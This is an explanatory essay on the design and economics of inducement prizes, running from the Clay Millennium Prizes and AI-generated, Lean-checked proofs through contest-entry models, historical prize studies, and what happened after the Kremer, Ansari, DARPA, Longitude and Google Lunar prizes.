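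The Clay Mathematics Institute relies on other people to do most of the judging for its Millennium Prizes. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which its board approved in 2018, nobody can submit a solution directly to the Institute. The author must first publish it in an outlet with expert referees. At least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept the solution. The Institute can judge that acceptance by looking at the papers, conferences and awards devoted to the solution. It may appoint a committee to examine the solution in detail only after these conditions are met. The committee must have at least three people, two of them experts in the area.

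Although the Millennium Prize Problems are exactly defined, the Clay Mathematics Institute has sole discretion at every stage of judging solutions and need not explain its decisions. It can also share a prize with the author of earlier work on which the solution depends. The process has been slow. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and the Institute awarded him the prize in 2010, but he turned it down.

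Even a mathematical target can contain a loophole. One of the seven problems is to determine whether a smooth flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can develop a point where the speed becomes infinite. The official wording allows an outside force to act on the fluid. Most experts leave this force out, having assumed it made no difference. In September 2026 OpenAI proved that the speed can become infinite, using a method that depends on the force. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* points out that this solves the problem as written, but perhaps not the one many experts had in mind.

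Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was thrilled the problem had been solved. In November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a 79-page paper on the version of the problem without an outside force.

The physicists who wrote the description of another Clay problem, on the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, foresaw a shortcut and ruled it out, whereas nobody seems to have foreseen the one in the Navier–Stokes problem. The Yang–Mills description excludes a weak kind of proof that the theory exists unless the author also establishes further properties. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had proved the existence part. According to *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics site, OpenAI's proof was of the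 excluded kind.

### What computer-checked proof does to the cost of judging

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs that a computer can check step by step. The kernel, the small program that does the checking, could have bugs, but programmers have written several versions of it in different languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains.

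Until recently, translating a proof into Lean took so much work that it saved judges little effort. The mathematician Floris van Doorn said in Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI* that translating a one-page textbook proof could take days or weeks. In 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his proofs, and the work took half a year. OpenAI's models translated the Navier–Stokes proof in 17 hours.

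Computers can now check even very long proofs in minutes. Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. He released the proof on 20 November 2026 as about 17 million lines of Lean code, too many for a person to read. One independent checker accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The next day the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. They had checked an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

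Somebody still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the one the sponsor asked for. This was easy for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib already contained a formal statement that reviewers could compare with the theorem. A sponsor could make this step routine by publishing a formal statement along with the prize. Experts would then have to write the statement and look for loopholes before the contest. But a faithful formal version of the Navier–Stokes problem would still have included the outside force.

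The Clay Institute's president, Martin Bridson, says it has not yet decided what to do about the Riemann prize, according to The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* He told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". He called the proof "an announcement of historic significance" and said that understanding it would take time, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

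The existing rules do not mention AI. They would not allow an award before late November 2028 even if a suitable journal had published the proof the day it was released. Referees cannot review 17 million lines in the usual way, but the Institute can relax its publication conditions if experts advise that a solution is probably correct. A two-year wait gives mathematicians time to work out what the proof means and who deserves credit, though it now does little to establish correctness.

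### When an AI system can enter thousands of solutions

Prizes traditionally rely on the effort of entering to limit the number of bad entries, because someone who has to spend years on an attempt has a reason to check it before submitting it. AI systems weaken that limit by reducing the effort needed. OpenAI released 719 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. Mehta notes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that even computer checks can be wrong.

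A jury that is careful enough for ten entries may not be careful enough for thousands. If a jury wrongly accepts one bad entry in a thousand, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten bad entries is about 1 percent. With 5,000 bad entries, the chance is more than 99 percent, and the jury would accept about five on average. If each entry takes an expert one day, reading 5,000 would take about twenty working years. Requiring a Lean proof solves this for mathematics, since a computer rejects flawed arguments at almost no cost. Most other fields have no equivalent, so a sponsor there would have to limit entries, charge for them or accept more mistakes.

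Prize money also matters less to the companies that run these systems. OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, and one of its researchers estimated that the computing cost several million dollars, well above the $1 million prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that the company said it did not intend to claim the prize. The Clay list may still have influenced its choice of problem, because solving a famous problem is good publicity.

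OpenAI acknowledged that rumours of Buckmaster and Alpöge's progress had inspired its work. The two men had planned to make their computer-generated proofs of related results readable, but felt forced by the race to publish early. Buckmaster apologised for one of the papers, which he described as "AI slop".

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Principal Activities* states that the prizes were meant to draw attention to hard problems and the importance of working on them, so a solution should be readable as well as correct. The Institute's research fellowships and conference are among its largest activities by budget. For most of the history of mathematics, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so a prize for a proof also paid for an explanation. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that, with software, a proof no longer has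 to come with an explanation. Alpöge says he has not yet mastered parts of the argument that Claude supplied.

### Improving the measure instead of the goal

When a sponsor rewards a measure that stands in for its goal, entrants work to improve the measure. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once officials use them for control. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this formally in 1991. If someone has to divide effort between two tasks and the funder can measure only one, a larger reward for that one draws effort away from the other, so a bigger prize can make the problem worse. In Netflix's contest, entrants neglected to keep the system simple enough to run.

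Hidden tests stop entrants from memorising the answers, but they lose their value if entrants can try too often. If a team submits 1,000 equally good systems to a test on which luck typically moves a score by one point, the best result will, on average, overstate the system's quality by more than three points. Netflix's second hidden set guarded against this, and CASP uses new proteins in every round. New tests cost money, and secrecy makes it harder for entrants to learn from their mistakes. A hidden test also cannot correct a badly chosen measure. Netflix's well-designed test accurately measured something the company turned out not to need very much.

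Repeated rounds let the organisers change the measure once they see how entrants have exploited or outgrown it. This requires permanent staff and a supply of new material, so the contest needs continuous funding even if its prizes are small. If the organisers replace an outdated test, they also lose the ability to compare results over time.

A jury can consider things that a score doesn't measure, such as whether anyone else could build the winning device. Publishing the criteria in advance limits favouritism and gives entrants a target, though they can also exploit the criteria. A sponsor can reduce the cost of judging by screening entries with an automatic test and having the jury examine only those that pass. But it has to announce both stages at the start, or entrants will have the same grievance as Harrison.

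## How a prize attracts entrants, and what the competition costs

Once a sponsor has set a target and chosen how to judge it, the size of the prize largely determines how many teams compete. More teams make a solution more likely, but each one spends money, and most will fail or finish behind the winner. A simple model shows why the same prize can attract too many teams for one problem and too few for another.

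### How many teams enter

Suppose n teams enter. Each spends c and succeeds with probability q, independently of the others. If several succeed, each has an equal chance of collecting the prize, P. All the teams fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so the sponsor pays out with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Because the teams are alike, each can expect to receive

P × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ] / n.

This amount falls as n rises. Teams that care only about the money will keep entering until one more would push it below c.

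Suppose there is a $10 million prize for a problem on which each attempt costs $1 million and succeeds one time in five. With eight teams, each can expect to win $1.04 million on average, slightly more than its costs. A ninth team would reduce that average to $0.96 million, so it stays out. The chance that at least one of the eight succeeds is 83 percent.

Whether eight is a good number depends on what the result is worth to society, which the teams have no reason to consider. The nth team changes the outcome only if it succeeds and all the others fail, which has probability q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. If the result is worth V, adding that team is worthwhile for society as long as V × q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ is at least c. The efficient number of teams is therefore four if the result is worth $10 million and fourteen if it is worth $100 million.

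| Teams | Chance of a solution | Expected prize per team | Net benefit if the result is worth $10m | Net benefit if the result is worth $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $2.00m | $1.0m | $19.0m |
| 4 | 59% | $1.48m | $1.9m | $55.0m |
| 8 | 83% | $1.04m | $0.3m | $75.2m |
| 9 | 87% | $0.96m | −$0.3m | $77.6m |
| 14 | 96% | $0.68m | −$4.4m | $81.6m |

The eighth team expects to receive $1.04 million, but it raises the chance of a solution by only about 4 percentage points. Most of that expected money would otherwise go to another team that solved the problem. If the result is worth $10 million, the eighth team's contribution is worth $0.42 million, less than half of what the team spends. If the result is worth $100 million, the contribution is worth $4.2 million.

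A sponsor can correct the number of entrants by changing the prize. In this example, a $7 million prize would attract four teams and a $15 million prize would attract fourteen. The best prize is less than the full value of the result, because a $100 million prize for the $100 million result would attract 99 teams, which together would spend almost $100 million.

But to choose the right prize, the sponsor needs to know what an attempt costs and how likely it is to succeed. If the true chance of success were 10 percent instead of 20, the $7 million prize would attract nobody. If it were 40 percent, six teams would enter when three would be best.

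### Failed attempts and teams without capital

The eight teams in this example spend $8 million between them, and the sponsor can expect to pay out $8.3 million. The winner receives $10 million after spending $1 million, but nearly all of that money goes to cover the attempts that win nothing.

A prize has to compensate teams for the risk of solving the problem without being paid, as well as the risk of failing. On average, 1.6 of the eight teams solve the problem, but only one can collect the prize, so a team that succeeds has about a 52 percent chance of being paid.

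Entering is also risky. Each team has about a 10 percent chance of winning, so even a company that entered ten such contests would have about a one-in-three chance of winning none.

The cost of waiting for the prize money reduces entry further. If every team waited five years and paid 12 percent a year for capital, each would need expected winnings of $1.76 million to break even. Only two teams would then enter for the $10 million prize instead of eight, and the chance of a solution would fall from 83 to 36 percent. The sponsor would have to offer about $17 million to attract all eight.

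If only some teams face that cost, the prize partly favors teams with access to money. Suppose only three teams can afford to enter. On average, each then wins $1.63 million after spending $1 million, a profit of $630,000, but the chance that at least one of them solves the problem is only 49 percent.

### Secrecy and duplicated work

Competition for one prize also gives teams a reason to hide what they learn. Suppose two teams each have a 20 percent chance of solving the problem, and one discovers something that would double the other's chance. Sharing the discovery would raise the probability that at least one team solves the problem from 36 to 52 percent, but it would reduce the expected winnings of the team that made it from $1.8 million to $1.6 million.

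News of progress alone can attract a rival, as it did with OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes problem, so secrecy can be just as useful in a race for credit. Researchers with grants also compete for credit, but they usually keep their funding when someone else finishes first.

A sponsor can require the winner to publish, but this doesn't help the other teams while they are still working, and it may deter people whose secrets are valuable. In 1760 London's Society of Arts advertised a reward for a method of catching rats. Several people applied, but none explained their method well enough to win. A member of the Society thought the reward was too small to persuade a man to reveal the secret of his livelihood.

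Teams do not share their work, so they often repeat one another's. Whether this is wasteful depends on how different their approaches are. The 83 percent figure assumes that each team's chance of success is independent of the others'. If all the teams instead used the same method, with a 20 percent chance that it works for everybody and an 80 percent chance that it works for nobody, the $10 million prize would attract two teams. The second would add $1 million in costs without making a solution any more likely.

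Real contests fall between these extremes. Several teams may try variations on one method while another tries something unusual. Extra entrants are most useful when nobody knows which method will work and the entrants disagree about it, and they add little when everyone agrees on the method and only has to carry it out.

### When more rivals help

In many economic models, small contests work best, and in some the ideal number of competitors is two, because each person's effort is less likely to win as more rivals join. Yet sponsors often let anybody enter. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied the effect of extra rivals using data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests.

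In TopCoder's regular events, programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and automatic tests scored their code. The company divided the entrants, typically several hundred, into virtual rooms of up to 20 people who competed mainly with each other. Rooms working on the same problem varied in size, partly because some people who signed up did not appear. These people did not know the problems or their opponents in advance, so their absence was close to random. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare large and small rooms on the same problem, after adjusting for the programmers' skill ratings.

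The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, counting each room's work on each problem as one contest. Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, from a typical average of 283. The best score fell by 0.9 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits the idea that each person tries less hard in a larger group, but the group has more chances of producing an exceptional answer.

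The effect on the best score depended on the problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry, and had fairly standard solutions. The rest combined fields, and it was less obvious how to begin. One of these, about a basketball strategy, required geometry, graph theory and other mathematics, and 47 of the 338 people who opened it submitted a correct solution.

Each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5.5 points on single-field problems and raised it by about 2.2 points on mixed problems. The difference between the two kinds of problem is statistically significant, but the reported standard errors suggest that the 2.2-point rise could be due to chance. The study's evidence that extra rivals do less harm on uncertain problems is therefore stronger than its evidence that they improve the best result.

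The TopCoder study also covers a narrow range of conditions. Almost all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, so the results may not apply to a choice between two entrants and twenty. The programmers risked 75 minutes rather than years of work or a laboratory's budget. Only about a third of TopCoder's contests of this kind offered cash. Rivals lowered average scores by a similar amount in the contests without it, so the programmers seem to have cared a good deal about their rankings.

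Theorists have since revised the argument for small contests. A 2008 paper by Terwiesch and Xu, *Innovation contests, open innovation, and multiagent problem solving*, argued that every entrant reduces effort when more people join. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects mistakes in that theory and finds that some of the most expert entrants may work harder, because the best rival in a larger field is harder to beat. Korpeoglu's 2015 dissertation concludes that opening a contest to everyone is more likely to be the best choice than earlier work claimed.

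Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026), in *Search Contests*, model a contest in which each attempt costs c and produces a result of random quality. Each competitor decides when to stop and submit, and the best submission wins the prize, W. With no limit on attempts, each of N competitors keeps trying until they get a result in the top fraction Nc/W of all possible results, and their expected total spending is exactly W.

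Suppose the prize is $10 million and an attempt costs $100,000. With two competitors, each keeps trying until it gets a result in the top 2 percent, which takes 50 attempts on average. With ten, each stops at a result in the top 10 percent, which takes ten attempts on average. Total expected spending is $10 million in both cases, but the winning result is slightly better with two competitors. On average, it is in the top 0.67 percent of possibilities, compared with the top 0.91 percent with ten. Two is therefore the best number when competitors can make as many attempts as they like, whatever the distribution of results.

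A deadline can reverse this conclusion. If each competitor has time for only a few attempts, two of them may never find an outstanding result, however patient they are. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that larger contests become better when attempts are limited and the distribution of results has a heavy tail, meaning that rare results are far better than typical ones. They also show that additional rivals can make competitors more selective when attempts are limited and cheap, correcting an influential 1995 paper by the economist Curtis Taylor, which claimed that additional rivals always make competitors less selective.

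The model assumes that all competitors are equally able and have access to the same possibilities. Real teams differ, so a sponsor who admits only two also has to pick the right two. A sponsor who can do that could consider paying them to do the work instead of offering a prize.

### Medals and cash at the Royal Agricultural Society

TopCoder's data show how people perform once they have entered a contest, but not whether prizes lead to more invention. Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) studied that question in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, using the farm machinery competitions that the Royal Agricultural Society of England held at its annual shows. Between 1839 and 1939 the Society received 15,032 entries and made 1,986 awards.

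The Society announced most prizes a year in advance and tested the machines thoroughly. It ran reapers on working farms and measured the force horses needed to pull each plough. Its judges could withhold a prize. In 1877 they decided that none of the sheaf-binding machines deserved the gold medal, and awarded it the following year to an improved machine by the American manufacturer Cyrus McCormick.

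The cash prizes were small, averaging about a third of the sale price of a single winning machine. In 1848 manufacturers were unanimous that the prize money did not cover even the winners' expenses and lost time. They also competed because the Society's approval was good advertising. Some established firms disliked the system for that reason, and in 1855 a group of them complained that it was an "undue stimulus to competition".

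Brunt and colleagues divided the machinery into twelve categories and tested whether entries rose when the Society offered more for a category. Doubling the prize money for a category increased entries by about 7 percent, and each additional medal increased them by about 12 percent. Doubling the number of cash prizes while keeping their average value the same increased entries by 23 percent, but larger prizes did not attract more entries. Inventors seem to have cared more about the chance to win something from the Society than about the amount.

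More entries do not necessarily mean more invention, so Brunt and colleagues also counted patents. They found no clear effect of either cash or medals over the whole century. The effect is hard to measure partly because the Society could have offered prizes in fields that were already advancing quickly, where patents would have risen anyway.

Between 1856 and 1872, however, the Society followed a fixed three-year rotation, offering prizes for tillage and drainage equipment in one year, machines for growing and harvesting crops in the next, and machines for preparing crops and cattle feed in the third. Since it had set the order in advance, its choice of category could not respond to the latest inventions. During these years, doubling the prize money raised the number of patents in a category by less than 1 percent, while each additional medal raised it by about 8 percent.

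Medals had a larger estimated effect on valuable patents. Owners had to pay £50 by the end of the third year to keep a patent, so renewal suggests that they thought it was valuable. Each additional medal raised the number of patents later renewed by about 18 percent, although this estimate was less certain once the analysis accounted for cash prizes.

Prizes might also have drawn inventors away from other machines. Brunt and colleagues found 454 people who entered at least twice during the rotation, of whom 95 changed category, but the prizes on offer did not make a change significantly more likely. They acknowledge that inventors may also have delayed their work, which is harder to rule out. Inventors knew when their category would come up, so some may have saved an invention or a patent application for the right year. Patents would then have risen in prize years and fallen in the years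 between, even if the total had stayed the same.

They also found a similar rise in patents among inventors who never entered the competitions. They suggest that inventors learned from the prizes which machines farmers needed. If so, part of the benefit came from the announcement and did not depend on anyone trying to win. The evidence that gold medals had a particularly large effect is weaker, because the Society announced only 16 in the years studied, six of them for harvesting machinery.

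### Why inventors avoided the Society of Arts

The Royal Agricultural Society let inventors patent the machines they entered, so a prize added to what they could earn from sales. The Society of Arts, now the Royal Society of Arts, refused to give prizes for patented inventions and required winners to give up any claim to a patent.

Khan (2017), in *Prestige and Profit*, studied a random sample of about 2,500 of the Society's awards from 1754 to 1850 and found that only 14.8 percent were for things that could have been patented. This is partly because more than half the money the Society paid out before 1783 went to the fine arts and miscellaneous subjects. But even in manufacturing, only 37 percent of the awards were for patentable inventions.

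The choices of individual inventors are more direct evidence. John Morris, a carpenter, turned down twenty guineas for his improved window shutters because he preferred a patent. Bryan Donkin, a vice-president of the Society, received gold medals for two minor devices but patented his major inventions in printing and textiles. Adam Scott accepted thirty guineas for a plough on condition that it would sell for two and a half guineas. He then sold it at four times that price under a patent in another person's name, and the Society banned him from future awards.

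Maurer and Scotchmer give a later example from outside the Society. John Hyatt invented celluloid to win a prize for replacing the ivory in billiard balls. When he realised celluloid had many other uses, he patented it instead of claiming the prize.

Khan also found that winners with more patents tended to receive smaller cash awards from the Society. She concludes that inventors patented their most valuable work and brought the rest to the Society, which is a form of adverse selection. She also reports that medals tended to go to fields that later produced fewer patents. This is weaker evidence, because the Society's wealthy members had their own reasons for favouring those fields.

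Many of the Society's offers attracted no response. Between 1754 and 1782 it offered about £150,000 in cash and medals and awarded about £28,000. The first figure counts some prizes more than once, because the Society repeated unclaimed offers in later years. Some prizes were too small. In 1760 the Society offered £10 for producing marbled paper, and raised this to £100 after potential applicants complained that the process was worth far more commercially.

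An inventor in this position has to compare the expected prize with both the cost of the invention and what it could earn elsewhere. A prize that rules out a patent has to be worth more than the patent, so a modest prize will mostly attract inventions with little commercial value. That may suit a sponsor who wants something nobody can sell, but it is a poor way to find the most profitable inventions.

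### Do prizes draw many times their value in spending?

Supporters of prizes often point out that entrants spend far more than the sponsor. According to Brunt and colleagues, 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE. Sponsors can present this as a return of ten to one.

The ratio is everything the entrants spent, including on failed and duplicated work, divided by the advertised prize. It leaves out the cost of running the contest, which can be larger than the prize. In 1878 the Royal Agricultural Society's trials cost an estimated £2,000 a year. The society was then offering roughly five to ten awards a year, and a typical cash prize was about £50, so the prizes would have cost only a few hundred pounds.

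Each team enters only if its expected prize is at least c, so the cash alone can explain total spending, nc, only up to the amount the sponsor expects to pay, which is at most P. In the worked example, eight teams spend $8 million for a $10 million prize, a spending-to-prize ratio of 0.8. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model with unlimited attempts, the expected ratio is exactly one.

Something else must therefore explain at least $90 million of the Ansari teams' spending. Teams may have hoped to sell spaceflights later, or their backers may have wanted publicity. Some may have overestimated their chances of winning. The prize could still have prompted much of this spending by drawing attention to private spaceflight, but some teams might have spent the money without it. The ten-to-one ratio of spending to prize money therefore doesn't show how much of the spending the prize caused.

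Suppose entrants spend $100 million on a contest. If they would have spent $60 million on the same work anyway and moved another $25 million from similar projects, the prize added only $15 million of research. To estimate the added amount, researchers have to work out what entrants would have done without the prize. Brunt and colleagues attempted this for farm machinery by comparing categories as the prizes rotated among them. Manufacturers said that even winning did not cover their costs, yet doubling the prize money hardly increased patenting.

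Published ratios also tend to come from famous contests, because a prize that attracts few serious entries is unlikely to be cited as an example of how much private money prizes can raise.

The entrants and their backers bear most of the losses. Only one of the 26 Ansari teams received the $10 million. The teams' spending cost the sponsor nothing, but it paid for engineers and equipment that could have done other work. Some of the losing teams' work may have been useful later, and the ratio does not measure that either.

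A higher ratio of spending to prize money can even be a sign of waste. In the worked example, when the result is worth $10 million, cutting the prize from $10 million to $7 million reduces the number of teams from eight to four. The ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.57, while the net benefit to society rises from $0.3 million to $1.9 million.

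## What happens to the work after a prize is won or expires

Once a sponsor has paid a prize, everyone who worked on the problem needs a new reason to continue. In the example of eight teams competing for $10 million, the winner can spend the money on anything, and the backers of the other seven no longer have a prize to hope for. Some of those seven may have had better methods than the winner or been a month from finishing. They also lose the deadline and common rules that kept all the teams working on one problem at the same time. If the prize expires unclaimed, all eight teams are in this position.

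An entry that meets a target is usually a prototype. Before other people can rely on it, somebody has to repeat the result, find out where it fails, make it cheaper and keep it working. The sponsor pays for none of this unless the target includes it. A researcher whose grant runs out can go back to a funder who already knows the work. After a prize, the work continues only if a market, contract, grant or another prize pays for it. The Board of Longitude was unusual because it lasted for decades and paid for such work itself.

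The importance of what happens to the work afterward depends on how the prize ends. A team may reach the target and leave no need for further work, or it may reach the target while the need behind it remains. The prize may also expire without anyone reaching the target.

Nobody seems to have counted how often prizes end in each of these ways, and the partial figures cover only unclaimed prizes. The Society of Arts' early awards came to less than a fifth of its offers, counting repeated offers each time. By 2025, 25 years after the Clay Institute made its offer, mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium problems. The best-known modern prizes are useful for seeing how work continues or stops, but not for estimating how often, because people remember them for a spectacular achievement or a large unclaimed sum.

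### When nobody needs more than the target

In 1959 the British industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for a human-powered aircraft that could fly a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. At first only British teams could enter, and none succeeded. In 1973 Kremer raised the prize to £50,000 and opened it to all nationalities. The American engineer Paul MacCready won it in August 1977 with the Gossamer Condor, a light aircraft that his team could repair within hours of a crash.

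Kremer then offered £100,000 for a flight across the English Channel, which MacCready's team won in June 1979. Prizes for speed followed, and in 1984 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won £20,000 for flying a 1,500-metre course in under three minutes. Each new target gave experienced builders a reason to carry on. Renewing the target solves the problem of the missing deadline only while somebody keeps supplying money and worthwhile targets.

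Human-powered flight has remained a pursuit for enthusiasts and students, because hardly anyone needs a pedal-powered aircraft. An MIT team relied on corporate sponsors to fly one from Crete to Santorini in 1988. A later Kremer prize of £50,000, for covering a marathon distance in under an hour, has been on offer for decades. The work still succeeded in answering the original question of whether a person could fly this way at all. Some of the skills also had commercial uses. MacCready's company, AeroVironment, went on to build solar-powered aircraft for NASA and small drones for the US military.

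Even a mathematical proof can need further work after it is announced. After Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, several groups of mathematicians spent about three years filling in the details. University salaries and grants paid for their work, so it did not depend on the Clay Institute's million-dollar prize.

### When the need outlasts the prize

Raymond Orteig, a New York hotel owner, offered $25,000 in 1919 for the first nonstop flight between New York and Paris. The offer lapsed after five years without a serious attempt, and Orteig renewed it. Six people died trying to win before Charles Lindbergh succeeded in May 1927. His single-seat aircraft cost about $10,600 to build and carried extra fuel where passengers might have sat, so it was no use as an airliner.

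Aviation already had other sources of money when Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927. Under a 1925 law, the US Post Office had begun hiring private companies to carry mail by air, and Lindbergh had flown one of these routes. The Guggenheim family's aeronautics fund, which spent roughly $3 million between 1926 and 1930, paid for his tour of the United States after the flight. American airlines carried about 6,000 passengers in 1926 and more than 170,000 in 1929. The flight's publicity probably helped, but mail contracts were an important source of the airlines' income. Pan American, which also depended on mail contracts, did not begin carrying passengers across the Atlantic by aeroplane until 1939.

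The Ansari X Prize had no established programme to follow it. SpaceShipOne won the $10 million on 4 October 2004, after the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had spent more than $20 million on the craft. It never flew again and was in a museum by the following year. Richard Branson's Virgin Galactic had already licensed the technology and hoped to fly passengers by 2007. An explosion during a ground test killed three workers that year, a crash killed a pilot in 2014, and the first commercial flight did not take place until 2023.

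Virgin Galactic flew its first commercial passengers in 2023, nineteen years after the Ansari X Prize was won, and the work in between cost far more than the $10 million prize. An Abu Dhabi investment company put $280 million into Virgin Galactic in 2009, and New Mexico spent about $220 million on a spaceport for it to use. The company's new ship, SpaceShipTwo, never reached the 100 kilometres that the prize had required, and the company retired it in 2024 to build a replacement. The winning flights had shown that a small private team could reach space. Making the trip safe and regular enough to sell was a much larger job and depended on investors who were willing to wait.

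DARPA's driverless vehicle races are the strongest example of prizes leading to lasting work. In March 2004, 15 vehicles set off on a 142-mile course across the Mojave Desert, with $1 million for the first to finish within ten hours (DARPA, 2014). The best travelled 7.5 miles, and DARPA announced a second race the next day. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won $2 million. A third race, in 2007, was held in a mock town with other traffic, and a team led by Carnegie Mellon University won $2 million.

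Tweney's *Eyes on the Prize* describes DARPA's role as stimulating research and leaving others to develop the applications. Google became the most important of these developers. In 2009 it started a driverless car project under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and hired Chris Urmson, the technical leader of the Carnegie Mellon team. According to figures from a later lawsuit, Google had spent about $1.1 billion on the project by the end of 2015, more than 250 times what DARPA paid the two winning teams. The project became Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

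Losing entrants mattered as well. David Hall, who ran a loudspeaker company called Velodyne, entered the early races and then developed a spinning laser sensor. Five of the six vehicles that finished in 2007 carried it.

According to Physics Today's *incentive prizes reinvented to solve problems*, X Prize founder Peter Diamandis contrasts the races with the Defense Department's spending of well over $200 million on autonomous vehicles between 1980 and 2000. The comparison undervalues the earlier spending, because Carnegie Mellon had been building driverless vehicles with DARPA's money since the 1980s. DARPA also paid eleven of the 2007 teams up to $1 million each in advance. The races brought in new people and showed them that the problem was solvable, but the winners had earlier work and funding to build on.

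DARPA wanted vehicles that could replace people in dangerous military work such as driving supply convoys, and Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. The armed forces fell far short of that goal. Technology companies continued the work because they saw a civilian market worth billions.

The Longitude Prize on antimicrobial resistance addressed a need with a much weaker market. Bacteria evolve to survive antibiotics, and doctors speed this up when they prescribe the drugs to patients who may not need them. In 2014 the British innovation foundation Nesta launched an £8 million prize for a quick test to show whether an infection was bacterial and which antibiotic would treat it. Its prize-running arm, Challenge Works, announced the winner on 12 June 2024 in *Winners of the £8m Longitude Prize on AMR announced* (2024). The winning machine, from Sysmex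 Astrego, detects bacteria in urine within 15 minutes and identifies a suitable antibiotic within 45.

The Longitude Prize influenced its winners. In the BBC's *£8m Longitude Prize won for tackling superbug rise*, Johan Elf of Uppsala University said they had been working on measurement technology when they heard about the prize and realised that their work could be useful against antibiotic resistance. But they found their next source of money in 2022, two years before the award, when Sysmex, a large Japanese diagnostics company, bought their startup.

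The test still needed evidence that it improves treatment. In 2023 NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to use, had judged it promising but had not recommended it for early routine use. NICE had too little evidence that the results would come quickly enough to change what doctors prescribed, and it was uncertain about the cost. Challenge Works' *Implementing rapid diagnostic tests for UTIs in the UK healthcare system* (2024) describes a study led by the University of Oxford that was evaluating the test in British surgeries at the time of the award. Two years later researchers were still studying its effect on prescribing, including in clinics in Spain (Martínez-Berganza Asensio, Largo-Rojo and colleagues, *Impact of PA-100 AST System Rapid Antibiotic Susceptibility Test on Antibiotic Prescription*, 2026).

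Even with good results, there may not be much demand for the test. Challenge Works reports that England's health service spent £47.6 million on seven million antibiotic prescriptions for these infections in 2019–20, or about £7 each. A clinic that buys the test therefore saves little on drugs, while much of the benefit goes to future patients whose antibiotics still work. Paying the inventor a lump sum does not give clinics more reason to buy it. The winning test also covers only urinary infections, five species of bacteria and five antibiotics, so most of the wider problem remains.

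Nesta's *Longitude Prize on AMR* acknowledges that keeping the contest open to anyone throughout, with no intermediate stages, made it hard to sustain momentum and to help teams turn early ideas into products. Challenge Works now runs its prizes in stages and supports the teams that advance. One of the more successful Longitude entrants, a group at the University of South Wales, had received that kind of help. It used a grant from the organisers to start work on a urine test, then raised private investment and formed a company, Llusern Scientific.

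### When nobody reaches the target

In 2007 Google offered $30 million in prizes for private Moon landings. Of this, $20 million would go to the first team to land a spacecraft, move 500 metres and send back high-definition video. After several extensions, the deadline passed on 31 March 2018 before any team had launched. Google had paid out around $6 million for intermediate achievements and kept the rest. The X Prize Foundation, which ran the contest, continued it without a cash prize.

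Several teams carried on, but by mid-November 2026 no former entrant had landed successfully, although people sometimes say otherwise. Both landers from the Japanese company ispace crashed, the second in June 2025 (Spaceflight Now, 2026). SpaceNews' *A vindication for NASAs CLPS program, and a victory for Firefly* lists the other recent private attempts, including two by Intuitive Machines, which had not entered the contest. Firefly Aerospace, which also had not entered, describes its own landing as the first fully successful commercial one (Michigan Public, 2025).

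| Company | Entered Google's contest? | Attempts to land on the Moon |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceIL (Israel) | Yes | Crashed in April 2019 |
| ispace (Japan) | Yes, as Team Hakuto | Crashed in April 2023 and June 2025 |
| Astrobotic (US) | Yes, until 2016 | First lander failed on the way in January 2024; the second was awaiting launch in November 2026 |
| Intuitive Machines (US) | No | Toppled over on landing in February 2024 and March 2025 |
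| Firefly Aerospace (US) | No | Landed successfully in March 2025 |

The mistake is understandable because SpaceIL reached lunar orbit, and XPRIZE announced a $1 million award to the team on 11 April 2019, the same day its lander crashed. The contest is also indirectly linked to Firefly's success, since Firefly agreed in 2019 to build a lander based on SpaceIL's design, although it later developed its own.

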